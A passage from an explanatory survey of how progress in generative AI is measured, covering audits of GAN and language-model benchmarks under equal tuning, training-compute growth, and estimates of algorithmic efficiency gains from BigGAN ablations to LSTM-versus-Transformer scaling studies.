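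Wasserstein GAN was better on average with these settings, since the mean of 50 runs is accurate to about 0.3 points. It would also lead if each method were judged by its best of 50 runs, with a score of about 50.0. But if each method were run only once, the older loss would score better about 13% of the time.

The effect can be much larger on harder data. In a follow-up study described below, the best of five runs on bedroom photographs scored 48.9, while the median run with the same settings scored 70.3.

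Lucic and colleagues therefore recommended comparing the distribution of scores at a fixed tuning budget. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, gave a way to do this from runs that researchers have already completed. For a score $V$ where higher is better, they estimate the expected best of $n$ trials as

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[V_n^*] = \sum_v v\,\big[\hat{P}(V \leq v)^n - \hat{P}(V < v)^n\big]$$

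Suppose three trials scored 60, 62 and 64. For $n = 2$, the best score is 64 with probability 5/9, 62 with probability 3/9 and 60 with probability 1/9, for an average of 62.9. This is slightly too low, because the formula allows the same trial to count twice. Averaging the best score over the three possible pairs of different trials gives 63.3. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that the estimator is biased and derived an unbiased one.

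Which model performs better can depend on how many trials each is given. Dodge and colleagues compared a simple statistical classifier with a neural network at judging the sentiment of film reviews. The simple classifier did better with up to about ten trials, and the neural network did better with more. In a random sample of 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, none reported everything that Dodge and colleagues said a reader needs in order to check for such effects.

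### How far the GAN result extends

On celebrity faces, WGAN-GP scored 30.0 and the older non-saturating loss scored 55.0, where lower is better. The best of 50 runs with the older loss should still score about 47.6, so lucky starting weights can't explain the difference. The choice of loss did matter in this test for faces, the subject where generated images improved most visibly.

The audit also kept the network architecture fixed, so it could not measure gains from better architectures. Lucic and colleagues warned that harder datasets might need many more parameters and that differences between methods might then grow. Their FIDs are much worse than the best reported at the time, partly because the network was small. Random search also favours methods with few hyperparameters, which they considered fair because it matches what users experience.

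O'Brien, Groh and Dubey (2018), in *Evaluating Generative Adversarial Networks on Explicitly Parameterized Distributions*, trained 16 GAN variants on artificial data from known formulas, so they could measure the distance between the generated and true distributions directly instead of using the FID. No variant did best on all three distance measures for any dataset, and many of the differences were marginal. Their networks had only four layers in total, so this supports the result for simple data but is weak evidence about photographs.

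Some of the same researchers extended the audit to larger networks and 128×128 images. In *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs*, Kurach, Lucic and colleagues (2018) compared losses separately from techniques that restrain the discriminator, such as WGAN-GP's gradient penalty and SN-GAN's spectral normalisation. They tried 24 settings from earlier papers and up to 240 more chosen by automatic search. The non-saturating loss remained a good default, but spectral normalisation produced clear gains. The table shows median FIDs over five runs for the best settings from earlier papers, all with the non-saturating loss.

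| Network | Images | No normalisation | Spectral normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 29.8 | 26.7 |
| Plain convolutional | Celebrity faces | 66.4 | 31.1 |
| Plain convolutional | Bedrooms | 180.4 | 63.5 |
| Residual | CIFAR-10 | 31.4 | 23.6 |
| Residual | Bedrooms | 161.0 | 70.3 |

A residual network adds each block's output to its input, which makes deep networks easier to train. Spectral normalisation helped both residual and non-residual networks, but it helped far more on the larger images than on CIFAR-10, so an audit confined to CIFAR-10 would have missed most of the benefit. Spectral normalisation also needed less tuning. In one comparison, it took at least six settings to reach an FID below 100 with the gradient penalty, while spectral normalisation gave a better result with two.

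Kurach and colleagues also reproduced the CIFAR-10 results of Miyato and colleagues, so the SN-GAN entry in the record has independent support. But they found that research groups computed the FID in different ways. Some compared generated images with training photographs and others with test photographs, and the number of images varied. These choices alone could change a score by more than 10%.

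### An old loss with a newer network

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, estimated how much the network itself had limited GANs. They started from StyleGAN2, the successor to StyleGAN, and removed all its special features at once, which left a network resembling DCGAN from 2015. They then added improvements in steps, training each version on 5 million images and keeping the networks roughly the same size. The FIDs are for 256×256 portraits from FFHQ.

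| Version | FID |
|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 7.52 |
| Stripped of its special features | 12.46 |
| With a new loss | 11.65 |
| With a residual network | 9.95 |
| With wider, more modern blocks (R3GAN) | 7.05 |

The new loss lowered the FID by 0.8 points and the new network lowered it by 4.6, so the network accounts for about 85% of the improvement. Some of the network's share may come from size, since its generator has about 23 million parameters and the old one had 18.9 million.

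The split also understates the importance of the loss, which made training stable enough for Huang and colleagues to change the network. Its main component, the relativistic loss, dates from 2018. With this loss, the discriminator scores how real a generated image looks relative to a particular real one, instead of scoring each image alone. Huang and colleagues combined it with penalties on steep changes in the discriminator's output, for both real and generated images.

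Another test compared the relativistic loss with the ordinary GAN loss on artificial images of 1,000 equally common kinds. With both penalties, the ordinary loss produced only 693 kinds and the relativistic loss produced all 1,000. With the penalty on real images alone, training failed for both losses. Changing the loss barely affected the FID on faces, but on this dataset the relativistic loss stopped the model from missing some kinds of image, a failure that has affected GANs since 2014.

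After full training, R3GAN reached an FID of 1.96 on CIFAR-10, where BigGAN had scored 14.73. In *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025) used a similar loss with a Transformer and reached 2.18 on 256×256 ImageNet images, compared with 6.95 for BigGAN. The ImageNet comparison is far from equal effort, because their generator has 602 million parameters against BigGAN's 112 million and its training relies on two other networks pretrained on images.

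### Language models under the same tuning

In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) retuned three language models, the LSTM and two designs from 2016 that had overtaken it. The first, the recurrent highway network, processes each word in several steps before moving to the next. The second, the NAS cell, came from an automated search through thousands of possible designs. An automatic tuner adjusted the learning rate, several kinds of dropout and other settings for each model. The scores below are perplexities, for models with about 24 million parameters unless marked.

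| Design | Penn Treebank, as published | Penn Treebank, retuned | WikiText-2, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 (28 million) | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| NAS cell | 64.0 (25 million) | 59.7 | 69.8 |

After retuning, the LSTM went from last to first on Penn Treebank. It also ranked first on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text about twice as large. Melis and colleagues retrained the best models from different starting weights and judged a gap of 1.0 in perplexity to be statistically reliable. The LSTM's lead over the NAS cell on Penn Treebank is just above that, and its other leads are much larger.

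The result was weaker on a third dataset, used to test character-by-character prediction, where the LSTM and the highway network were practically tied. Neither matched the best published highway network, but Melis and colleagues trained their models for only about a tenth as long as that network.

Settings tuned on one text also transferred poorly to another. An LSTM with the best Penn Treebank settings scored 76.3 on WikiText-2, and retuning improved the score to 65.9. Earlier papers had generally reused their Penn Treebank settings, so their WikiText-2 scores understated what the models could do.

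This changes the explanation for the Penn Treebank gains more than it changes their size. The series in the previous section began in 2014 with an LSTM at a perplexity of 78.4. The retuned LSTM has about the same number of parameters and scores 58.3, which lowers bits per word from 6.29 to 5.87. That is about four fifths of the fall to 5.77 by November 2017, and it required no new recurrent design.

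Tuning was only part of the cause. The retuned LSTM also used a form of dropout from 2015 and the same word representations for its input and output, an idea from 2016. Its perplexity was 64.5 without that dropout and 63.2 without the shared representations. The important improvements in method were small training techniques that worked with the old design.

### Text GANs and sampling temperature

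GANs for text seemed promising because an ordinary language model trains on real text but continues its own output when it generates, so early mistakes might lead to more. From 2016 on, a series of papers reported that text GANs produced better sentences than ordinary models. The scores they used usually measured quality but not variety, so a program that repeated one good sentence would get a perfect score.

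Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, showed that a single sampling setting could produce the same apparent gain. A language model computes a number $s_i$ for each possible next word and turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\alpha}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the temperature. If two words have $s$ values of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73% at temperature 1 and 88% at temperature 0.5. So lower temperatures make text more typical and less varied, much as truncation does for images.

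In one common test, a fixed LSTM with random parameters generates the training text, so researchers can calculate exactly how likely that LSTM would be to produce each sentence the tested model writes. Lower scores are better because they mean the sentences are more likely.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| IRL | 6.91 |
| Ordinary model, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
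| Ordinary model, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Ordinary model, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

The four GAN scores improve steadily, but the ordinary model went from last to first when Caccia and colleagues lowered its temperature, with no further training. The best score in the table came at a temperature of 0.001, where the model is useless as a generator because it produces practically the same sequence every time.

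A fair comparison must also measure variety. Caccia and colleagues ran each model at many temperatures and plotted quality against variety. The ordinary language model beat the established text GANs over the whole range. On news text at temperature 0.8, its BLEU score for matching phrases in real text was 0.32, compared with 0.27 for LeakGAN. Its sentences also overlapped less with one another, at 0.41 against 0.51. One newer alternative, whose objective was closer to an ordinary language model's, roughly tied with it on the artificial text.

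Caccia and colleagues built a text GAN from the best published ideas and gave it 300 tuning trials, six times as many as they gave an ordinary language model, but the ordinary model still performed better. The GANs that did best had first trained for a long time as ordinary language models and then changed only slowly.

BLEU is a doubtful measure of quality here. When Caccia and colleagues set the temperature so that the ordinary model's BLEU score equalled that of real text, many of its sentences made little sense. Its sentences were consistently good only when its score was about twice that of real text. But the GANs also lost on measures that use a second language model instead of phrase matching. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) narrowed the gap and slightly beat an ordinary model on one measure of overall quality and variety, but not on others.

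### The effect on a measured rate

Reporting the best run makes every score look better, but it inflates the rate of progress only if the practice grows over time. If every paper reported the best of ten runs with the same spread, the advantage would cancel out. But if the 2015 entry in the CIFAR-10 record were a typical run and the 2018 entry the best of 50, a spread of 1.9 would create 4.3 points of false progress. The FID without labels fell from 37.7 to 21.7 in 27 months, or 7.1 points a year. Removing the false progress would lower that rate to 5.2 points a year, which is still substantial, although groups computed the FID differently, which adds uncertainty.

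Gains over shorter intervals are much less secure. In the ten months from WGAN-GP to SN-GAN, the record score fell by 7.6 points, but Heusel and colleagues had already lowered WGAN-GP's score by 4.5 points just by giving its two networks different learning rates.

Equal tuning also makes old methods look better than they did originally. This reduces the progress credited to new methods, but it does not change how good the best available system was at each date. Penn Treebank perplexity did fall as recorded, which is what matters to a forecaster who wants to know what the best systems can do. But Melis and colleagues found that the new recurrent designs contributed close to nothing. Equal tuning hurt the text GANs more, eliminating their reported lead over ordinary models.

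These audits mostly did not cover the most visible image gains. Kurach and colleagues left BigGAN and StyleGAN to future work. *StudioGAN* (2022) later implemented 30 GANs in one code library and found that StyleGAN2 tended to produce more varied but lower-quality images than BigGAN, so shared code did not yield a single ranking. Tuning is also unlikely to explain the sharp rise in raters' error rate on small faces between WGAN-GP and Progressive GAN. But the leading image models of 2017 and 2018 also had larger training runs, and an audit that equalises only tuning cannot separate the effect of their methods from the effect of more computing.

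## How much came from more computing and how much from better methods

Between 2014 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew by a factor of hundreds or thousands, depending on the estimate, and part of the improvement in generated images and text came from that growth. Separating its effect from that of better methods requires measuring how fast training compute grew and how much less compute a newer method needed to match an older result.

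### Training compute from 2012 to 2018

The most quoted estimate of compute growth is OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, published in May 2018 and cited in later papers as *AI and Compute*. It runs from AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012, to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from October 2017. AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, which is about 18 doublings in 61 months, or one every 3.4 months.

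OpenAI estimated compute in two ways. The first counts operations. AlexNet performs 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per image, each worth two operations, and calculating the gradients triples the number of operations. With 1.2 million images seen 90 times each, the total is about $5 \times 10^{17}$ operations. The second method multiplies training time by hardware speed. AlexNet trained on two graphics cards for five to six days, which at a third of the cards' top speed also gives about $5 \times 10^{17}$. The two methods don't always agree this closely, and OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three.

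The 300,000-fold rise comes from the largest experiments of the time and ends with a program that plays Go. OpenAI listed the first GAN and the Transformer separately, among important results that needed only modest compute. The GAN of June 2014 used less than about $5 \times 10^{17}$ operations, no more than AlexNet, and the Transformer of June 2017 used about $8 \times 10^{18}$. Compute therefore rose at least 15-fold between the two in three years, while doubling every 3.4 months would have raised it about 1,500-fold.

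In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected data on 123 systems, compared with 15 in OpenAI's original trend. They found that compute had doubled about every six months since 2010, more slowly than OpenAI had estimated. They then refitted their data over different periods to find out why the two estimates differed.

| Period | Systems included | Number | Doubling time in months (95% interval) | Growth per year |
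|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 – December 2017 | All | 31 | 3.7 (2.8–6.2) | 9.5-fold |
| September 2012 – December 2017 | Without the largest | 24 | 4.5 (3.2–7.8) | 6.3-fold |
| December 2017 – February 2022 | All | 62 | 4.5 (3.3–7.1) | 6.3-fold |
| September 2012 – February 2022 | All | 93 | 5.7 (4.9–6.8) | 4.3-fold |

Over OpenAI's own dates, the larger sample gives nearly the same doubling time as the smaller one, so sample size explains little of the difference. The start date also matters little, since moving it from 2012 to 2010 changes the doubling time only from 5.7 to 5.6 months. The end date matters a great deal. Compute grew faster in each half of the period than over the whole, which is possible because the line fitted to the earlier half ends at about $10^{21}$ operations, while the line fitted to the later half starts at about a twentieth of that. A few enormous systems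 at the end of 2017 had pulled the earlier line up.

AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor AlphaGo Master are the most extreme of these. AlphaGo Zero cost $35 million by one estimate, compared with $4.6 million for GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. Sevilla and colleagues also cite a calculation that GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. A trend line therefore looks very steep if it ends with AlphaGo Zero and almost flat if it starts there.

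Sevilla and colleagues prefer to treat such systems as a separate trend that began in late 2015, when a few companies became willing to spend far more than before. They are not confident in the distinction, and they picked out the large systems by eye before choosing a numerical threshold to match. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI systems, used a simpler rule in its 2024 update, *Training compute of frontier AI models*, and followed the ten largest models at each date. Their training compute grew about 5.3-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024, but growth slowed around 2018. After that, it was 4.2-fold a year without the two AlphaGo programs and 3.3-fold with them. For all notable models, the rate over the whole period was 4.1-fold a year, and by September 2025 Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* put it at 4.4-fold.

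Over four years, compute grows about 18,000-fold if it doubles every 3.4 months, but about 340-fold if it doubles every 5.7 months. Subtracting the effect of compute from the progress of 2014 to 2018 therefore requires deciding whether to include AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, in the calculation. It probably doesn't belong there for image generators, because most of its compute went into simulating games to produce its own training data, and training a GAN on photographs has no equivalent step.

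### Scale and design inside BigGAN

Brock and colleagues turned SAGAN into BigGAN one step at a time and scored each version, which allows a closer look at where the gains came from. The scores below are without truncation.

| Version | Images per training step | Parameters (millions) | Inception Score | FID | Training steps before collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGAN | 256 | 81.5 | 52.52 | 18.65 | None in 1,000,000 |
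| Larger batch | 512 | 81.5 | 58.77 | 15.30 | None in 1,000,000 |
| Larger batch | 1,024 | 81.5 | 63.03 | 14.88 | None in 1,000,000 |
| Larger batch | 2,048 | 81.5 | 76.85 | 12.39 | 732,000 |
| Layers 50% wider | 2,048 | 173.5 | 92.98 | 9.54 | 295,000 |
| Shared label information | 2,048 | 160.6 | 94.94 | 9.18 | 185,000 |
| Noise fed to several layers | 2,048 | 158.3 | 98.76 | 8.73 | 152,000 |
| Orthogonal regularisation | 2,048 | 158.3 | 99.31 | 8.51 | 165,000 |
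| All three features, original width | 2,048 | 71.3 | 86.90 | 10.48 | 371,000 |

The eightfold larger batch accounts for 24.3 points of the 46.8-point rise in Inception Score, and the wider layers for 16.1. The changes designed specifically for BigGAN, which the researchers added later, contributed 6.3 points, or 14% of the total. Brock and colleagues suggest that a larger batch helps because it covers more of the kinds of image in the data, which gives both networks better gradients.

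The first increase in score may not be entirely due to batch size. The SAGAN scores match the published ones, so that baseline may not include the other changes Brock and colleagues made. They halved the learning rates, updated the discriminator twice per step and averaged the generator's weights over time. The score still rose by 18 points when they increased the batch size from 512 to 2,048 images and kept the rest of their set-up the same.

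The last row of the table shows that each cause's share depends on the order in which the changes are added. The three features add 6.3 points if the layers have already been widened, but 10.1 at the original width. Widening the layers adds 16.1 points if done first and 12.4 if done after adding the features. Neither order is more correct. One common solution is the Shapley value, which averages a factor's contribution over all possible orders. Here it is 8.2 points for the features and 14.3 for the extra width.

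We also can't tell from a higher score at a larger scale how much more computing the model used. SAGAN processed 256 images in each of a million steps, or 256 million images. The finished BigGAN had processed about 338 million, a third more, when it collapsed after 165,000 steps. Its layers were 50% wider, which requires about $1.5^2 = 2.25$ times as many operations per image, so the whole run took roughly three times as much compute, plus the extra discriminator updates. Much of the benefit of the larger batch thus came from using many chips at once rather than from performing many more operations in total.

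The design features look more important by this measure. Brock and colleagues report that sharing the label information between layers cut the number of steps needed for a given performance by 37%, and that feeding the noise to several layers cut it by a further 18%. Together, the two features reduced the steps to $0.63 \times 0.82 = 0.52$ of the original number, nearly halving the training needed, although they added only about six points to the score.

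Scaling also depended on methods from earlier papers. The starting point already included attention, spectral normalisation and the projection discriminator, and the table does not show how a batch size of 2,048 would have affected a DCGAN. Not every kind of scaling helped, as doubling the network's depth brought no improvement until Brock and colleagues redesigned its blocks for BigGAN-deep.

### Measuring a method by the compute it saves

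The halved training time is an example of a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute the old method would need to match a better one. If a new method takes 10 hours to reach a result that took the old one 40 hours on the same machine, its compute-equivalent gain is 4. Unlike points of Inception Score, this factor measures progress in the same unit for images, text and games. Algorithmic progress is the growth of this factor over time.

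Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured the gains from better methods by finding the least compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance at each date. They used AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, where the correct label was among the model's five best guesses 79.1% of the time. They trained newer classifiers from public code and calculated the compute each needed to reach that accuracy by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images seen. By 2019, the most efficient model, EfficientNet, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. It needed 22 times fewer passes through the data, and each pass took half as many operations. The compute needed halved about every 16 months, while Moore's law would have cut the cost of computing by a factor of 11 over the same seven years.

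The 44-fold figure depends partly on how long AlexNet was trained. It made 90 passes through the training data but had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62, and stopping there would have reduced the measured saving to 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule for lowering the newer models' learning rates, which often increased the measured efficiency two- to fourfold with little effect on final accuracy.

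The chosen level of accuracy can matter even more. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), an analysis of about a hundred image classifiers, found that the compute needed to label 60% of images correctly with a single guess halved every 7.7 months. For 84% it halved every 5.4 months, and for 88% every 0.67 months. As Epoch AI explains in its summary, early models might need almost unlimited compute to reach today's best accuracy, so a hard target makes better methods appear responsible for nearly all the progress. With an easy target, scaling up an old model works almost as well as using better methods. AlexNet's accuracy, about 63%, is near the easy end, yet the halving time there is still about half of Hernandez and Brown's 16 months.

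A statistical model fitted to all the classifiers at once estimated that efficiency doubled every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. By this estimate, about 45% of the progress came from more compute, 45% from better methods and 10% from more data. These figures are for programs that label photographs, and the efficiency of programs that generate them may have improved at a different rate.

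Translation is closer to generative AI, since a translation system generates text. Hernandez and Brown found that the Transformer of 2017 matched Seq2Seq, a pair of LSTMs from 2014, with 61 times less compute, which is equivalent to halving the compute needed every six months. The Transformer also matched GNMT, Google's 2016 system, with nine times less. OpenAI estimates that the published versions of Seq2Seq and the Transformer each took about $8 \times 10^{18}$ operations to train, so more compute can hardly explain why the Transformer translated better.

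Hernandez and Brown thought their figures understated total algorithmic progress, because counting starts only when some system reaches a capability and so leaves out the methods that made it reachable. They also multiplied OpenAI's 300,000-fold growth in compute by a 25-fold efficiency gain up to 2018, and concluded that the largest experiments had 7.5 million times more effective compute than in 2012. They called this part of the paper speculative. The compute trend ends with a Go program and the efficiency trend comes from image labelling, so the product does not describe any actual system.

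### A fitted rate for language models

Few language models reach exactly the same perplexity, so a fixed target leaves most of the record unused. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, instead fitted one formula to 231 results from 2012 to 2023 on Penn Treebank and two WikiText benchmarks. They began with a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss (the logarithm of its perplexity) from its size and training data:

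$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the amount of training text and $E$ is the loss that no model could avoid. The other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. To bring in better methods, Ho and colleagues replaced $N$ and $D$ with "effective" amounts that grow every year:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{\alpha'(Y - Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{\beta'(Y - Y_0)}$$

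where $Y$ is the year of publication and $Y_0$ a reference year. If the efficiency of data use doubled each year, for example, a 2018 model trained on 100 million words would perform like a 2017 model of the same effective size trained on 200 million. Training compute is about $6ND$, so the two rates of improvement add up. If $T_N$ and $T_D$ are the doubling times for the two kinds of efficiency, the doubling time for both together is $T_C = (1/T_N + 1/T_D)^{-1}$.

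Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula and tested how well each predicted results left out of the fit. Their preferred version omits $E$, which they couldn't estimate reliably from the data. It implies that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. From 2014 to 2018, the central rate would reduce the compute needed 52-fold, with the interval running from 10-fold to 1,600-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also found a very wide range when it estimated algorithmic progress directly from pairs of models.

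The data are sparse before 2017, so the rate is especially uncertain for the period of the first GANs and PixelRNN. When Ho and colleagues allowed the rate to change once, it appeared to rise markedly after the start of 2017, but other dates for the change gave only slight differences. They did not consider this strong evidence of an acceleration.

They also used Shapley values to break down the improvement from one model to the other in particular pairs. The Transformer in this table is Baevski and Auli's model from the WikiText-103 record.

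| From | To | Larger model | More data | Better methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 2012 | LSTM, 2016 | 12.7% | 46.5% | 40.8% |
| LSTM, 2016 | Transformer, 2018 | 79.3% | 0.0% | 20.8% |
| Recurrent network, 2012 | Transformer, 2018 | 40.8% | 26.3% | 32.9% |

By this account, about four fifths of the gain in language modelling between 2016 and 2018 came from larger models. But the methods column reflects a smooth eleven-year trend that the formula applies equally to every design, so it can't show a sudden jump from the switch to the Transformer. Ho and colleagues therefore fitted another version that gave Transformers a separate advantage. They estimated the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain at 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. The central estimate equals nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

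The fitted trend, extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, amounts to a 22,000-fold saving in computing. Ho and colleagues pointed out that no pair of models in their data shows even a 10,000-fold saving. They warned that recent methods might bring little or no benefit to very small models. If so, using every modern improvement would not be enough to make a tiny model match a huge one.

### What published results leave out

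Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argued that any rate estimated from published models can be distorted because researchers do not choose the size of a training run at random. Ho and colleagues' formula assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods in a given year, but some are ahead of others. A laboratory that discovers a good method in small experiments may then decide to train a larger or smaller model because of it.

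With only the data term, the true relationship in Whitfill's analysis is

$$\ln L = \ln B - \beta \ln D - \beta_{\text{year}}(Y - Y_0) - \beta\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is how much better a laboratory's methods are than the average for that year. The rate of algorithmic progress is $\beta_{\text{year}}/\beta$, the benefit of waiting a year compared with the benefit of more data. Because nobody observes $\epsilon$, the fit assigns its effect to whatever varies with it. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, data gets credit for both, $\beta$ comes out too high and progress looks too slow. If good methods let a laboratory win with less data, the error runs the other way.

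Whitfill simulated the problem using the real dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' sample. With true progress set at 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% when dataset size and unobserved quality had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. These estimates depend on how much laboratories differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

Some evidence suggests that the estimated rate of progress is too high. Experiments that hold the method fixed put $\beta$ at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. Because the estimate divides by $\beta$, a value nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, since the studies differ in many other ways. Ho and colleagues had already offered another explanation for their low value, the scale of the language models in their sample. They also acknowledge that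 better methods and larger models often arrived together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

If the ninefold correction applied to model size as well as data, the halving time would increase from 8.4 months to about six and a half years. Compute requirements would then have fallen only about threefold between 2012 and 2023. Whitfill recommended experiments that vary compute or methods directly, and the results of such experiments make a correction that large hard to believe.

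### The LSTM and the Transformer at different scales

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, rebuilt old and new language models and trained them on the same web text. They first replaced the components of a small modern Transformer one at a time, including the optimiser, the normalisation and the encoding of word positions. Most single changes since 2017 reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates, including the one for the switch from the LSTM, predicted a 21.7-fold saving, but a direct comparison between the LSTM and the full modern Transformer showed only a 7.9-fold saving.

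None of this came close to 22,000-fold, so Gundlach and colleagues tested whether the gains grow with scale. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of up to 20 and 29 million parameters respectively and fitted a curve to the best loss at each level of compute $C$. After subtracting an unavoidable loss of 1.9, they found

$$L_{\text{LSTM}} - 1.9 \propto C^{-0.067}, \qquad L_{\text{Transformer}} - 1.9 \propto C^{-0.093}$$

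The Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows, so no single number describes its advantage. Gundlach and colleagues therefore define the compute-equivalent gain as a function $f(C)$, such that the new method with compute $C/f(C)$ matches the old one with compute $C$. Setting the two losses equal gives

$$f(C) \propto C^{\,1 - 0.067/0.093} \approx C^{0.28}$$

Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute makes the Transformer's advantage about 1.9 times larger. The advantage was 7.9-fold at a fairly poor loss and 29-fold at a better loss that takes an LSTM about a hundred times as much compute to reach. Extending the curves to 2017 compute levels gives an advantage of about 77-fold. A Transformer with 2017 components improved with scale at almost the same rate as the modern one, so the later changes hardly affected that rate.

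The 77-fold figure is similar in size to the 61-fold saving that Hernandez and Brown found in translation, although the tasks differ and Seq2Seq was an older design. It is much larger than the central estimate of 7.2-fold by Ho and colleagues, whose formula assumed that Transformers lower the loss by the same percentage at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 60-fold estimate to Ho and colleagues, but the 61-fold result in Ho and colleagues' paper is cited from Hernandez and Brown.

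The larger estimates are sensitive to the assumptions used to extrapolate them. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the improvements they considered together reduce the compute needed by a factor of 3,360 at 2023 compute levels. Changing the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the measured loss at $10^{16}$ operations fixed, shifts that factor to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860.

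Tuning is another source of doubt, as it was in the audits of GANs and language models. Gundlach and colleagues based their LSTM on the recipe of Melis and colleagues and tuned its learning rate at many sizes, but they found very little research on how to scale LSTMs. Years of work went into scaling Transformers, and similar work on LSTMs might narrow the gap. But the test could also understate the Transformer's advantage, because the experiments used passages of only 128 word pieces, and Ho and colleagues note that Transformers may gain more from long passages.

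### Why the rate depends on the reference model

If a new method's advantage over an older one grows with scale, the measured rate of algorithmic progress can be positive even when methods don't change. Suppose that a Transformer trained with 10 units of compute matches an LSTM trained with 200, a 20-fold gain. The next year, someone trains the same Transformer design with 40 units, and an LSTM would need 1,200 to match it. The gain over the LSTM is now 30-fold, a 50% increase in a year, but there is no gain over the earlier Transformer because the design is the same.

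Gundlach and colleagues calculated the efficiency gains for a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers, which use only part of the network for each word. Their efficiency relative to the LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but relative to an ordinary Transformer it stays at about twofold, a growth rate of 0%. Both figures are correct, so a published rate means little unless the reference model is given.

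*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, concludes from these results that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of the method. It roughly estimates that improvements to the core learning method since 2018 come to less than tenfold, or around 30% a year, excluding the Transformer itself and a later correction to how developers divide compute between model size and data. The estimate also excludes better training data and faster software, so it doesn't cover everything that made language models cheaper to train.

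The experimental total is closer to Ho and colleagues' estimate than this criticism suggests. A 3,360-fold saving between 2012 and 2023 is 2.1-fold a year, or a halving time of about 11 months, which is inside their interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The larger disagreement is about the cause. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the total, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes whose benefit grows with compute: the switch to the Transformer and the later rebalancing of model size and data. Without the growth in compute, most of that saving would not have appeared.

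*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts this finding and shows why it matters for the usual calculation. Economists and forecasters often write capability as $K = A \cdot T$, where $T$ is training compute and $A$ is whatever compute doesn't explain. The paper contrasts this with an extreme alternative, $K = \min(A, T) \cdot T$, in which better methods help only when there is enough compute to use them. If $T$ stays at 10 while $A$ rises from 5 to 10, 20 and 40, the usual formula gives capabilities of 50, 100, 200 and 400, while the alternative gives 50, 100, 100 and 100. As long as compute keeps growing, both formulas may fit past data about equally well.

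How fast methods improved therefore also depended on a developer's budget. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for models trained with $10^{16}$ operations, a fiftieth of AlexNet's compute, methods might have improved only about 20-fold over a decade, while Moore's law would have made hardware 32 times more efficient. Companies that trained the largest models gained far more from the same published methods.

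## Turning a series of scores into a rate

A score that only ranks models can't measure how fast they improve. Suppose a chess program's strength doubles every year on the Bradley–Terry scale, where a player of strength $\gamma_1$ beats a player of strength $\gamma_2$ with probability $\gamma_1/(\gamma_1+\gamma_2)$ if there are no draws. The Elo rating is a logarithm of this strength (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026, *Two AI Metrics Diverged*), so the program's Elo rating rises by the same amount each year.

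| Year | Strength | Elo points gained | Games won against the original program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 120 | 67% |
| 2 | 4 | 241 | 80% |
| 3 | 8 | 361 | 89% |

All three measures rank the four versions in the same order. But strength accelerates, Elo rises steadily, and the win rate's growth slows from 17 points in the first year to 9 in the third.

The same thing can happen with any score. If $c$ is capability and the score is $s = g(c)$, where $g$ is an increasing function, then

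$$\frac{d^2s}{dt^2} = g'(c)\,\frac{d^2c}{dt^2} + g''(c)\left(\frac{dc}{dt}\right)^2$$

When progress is steady, the first term is zero. The score then accelerates if $g$ curves upwards and slows if it curves downwards, so any apparent change in the field's speed is due only to the shape of $g$.

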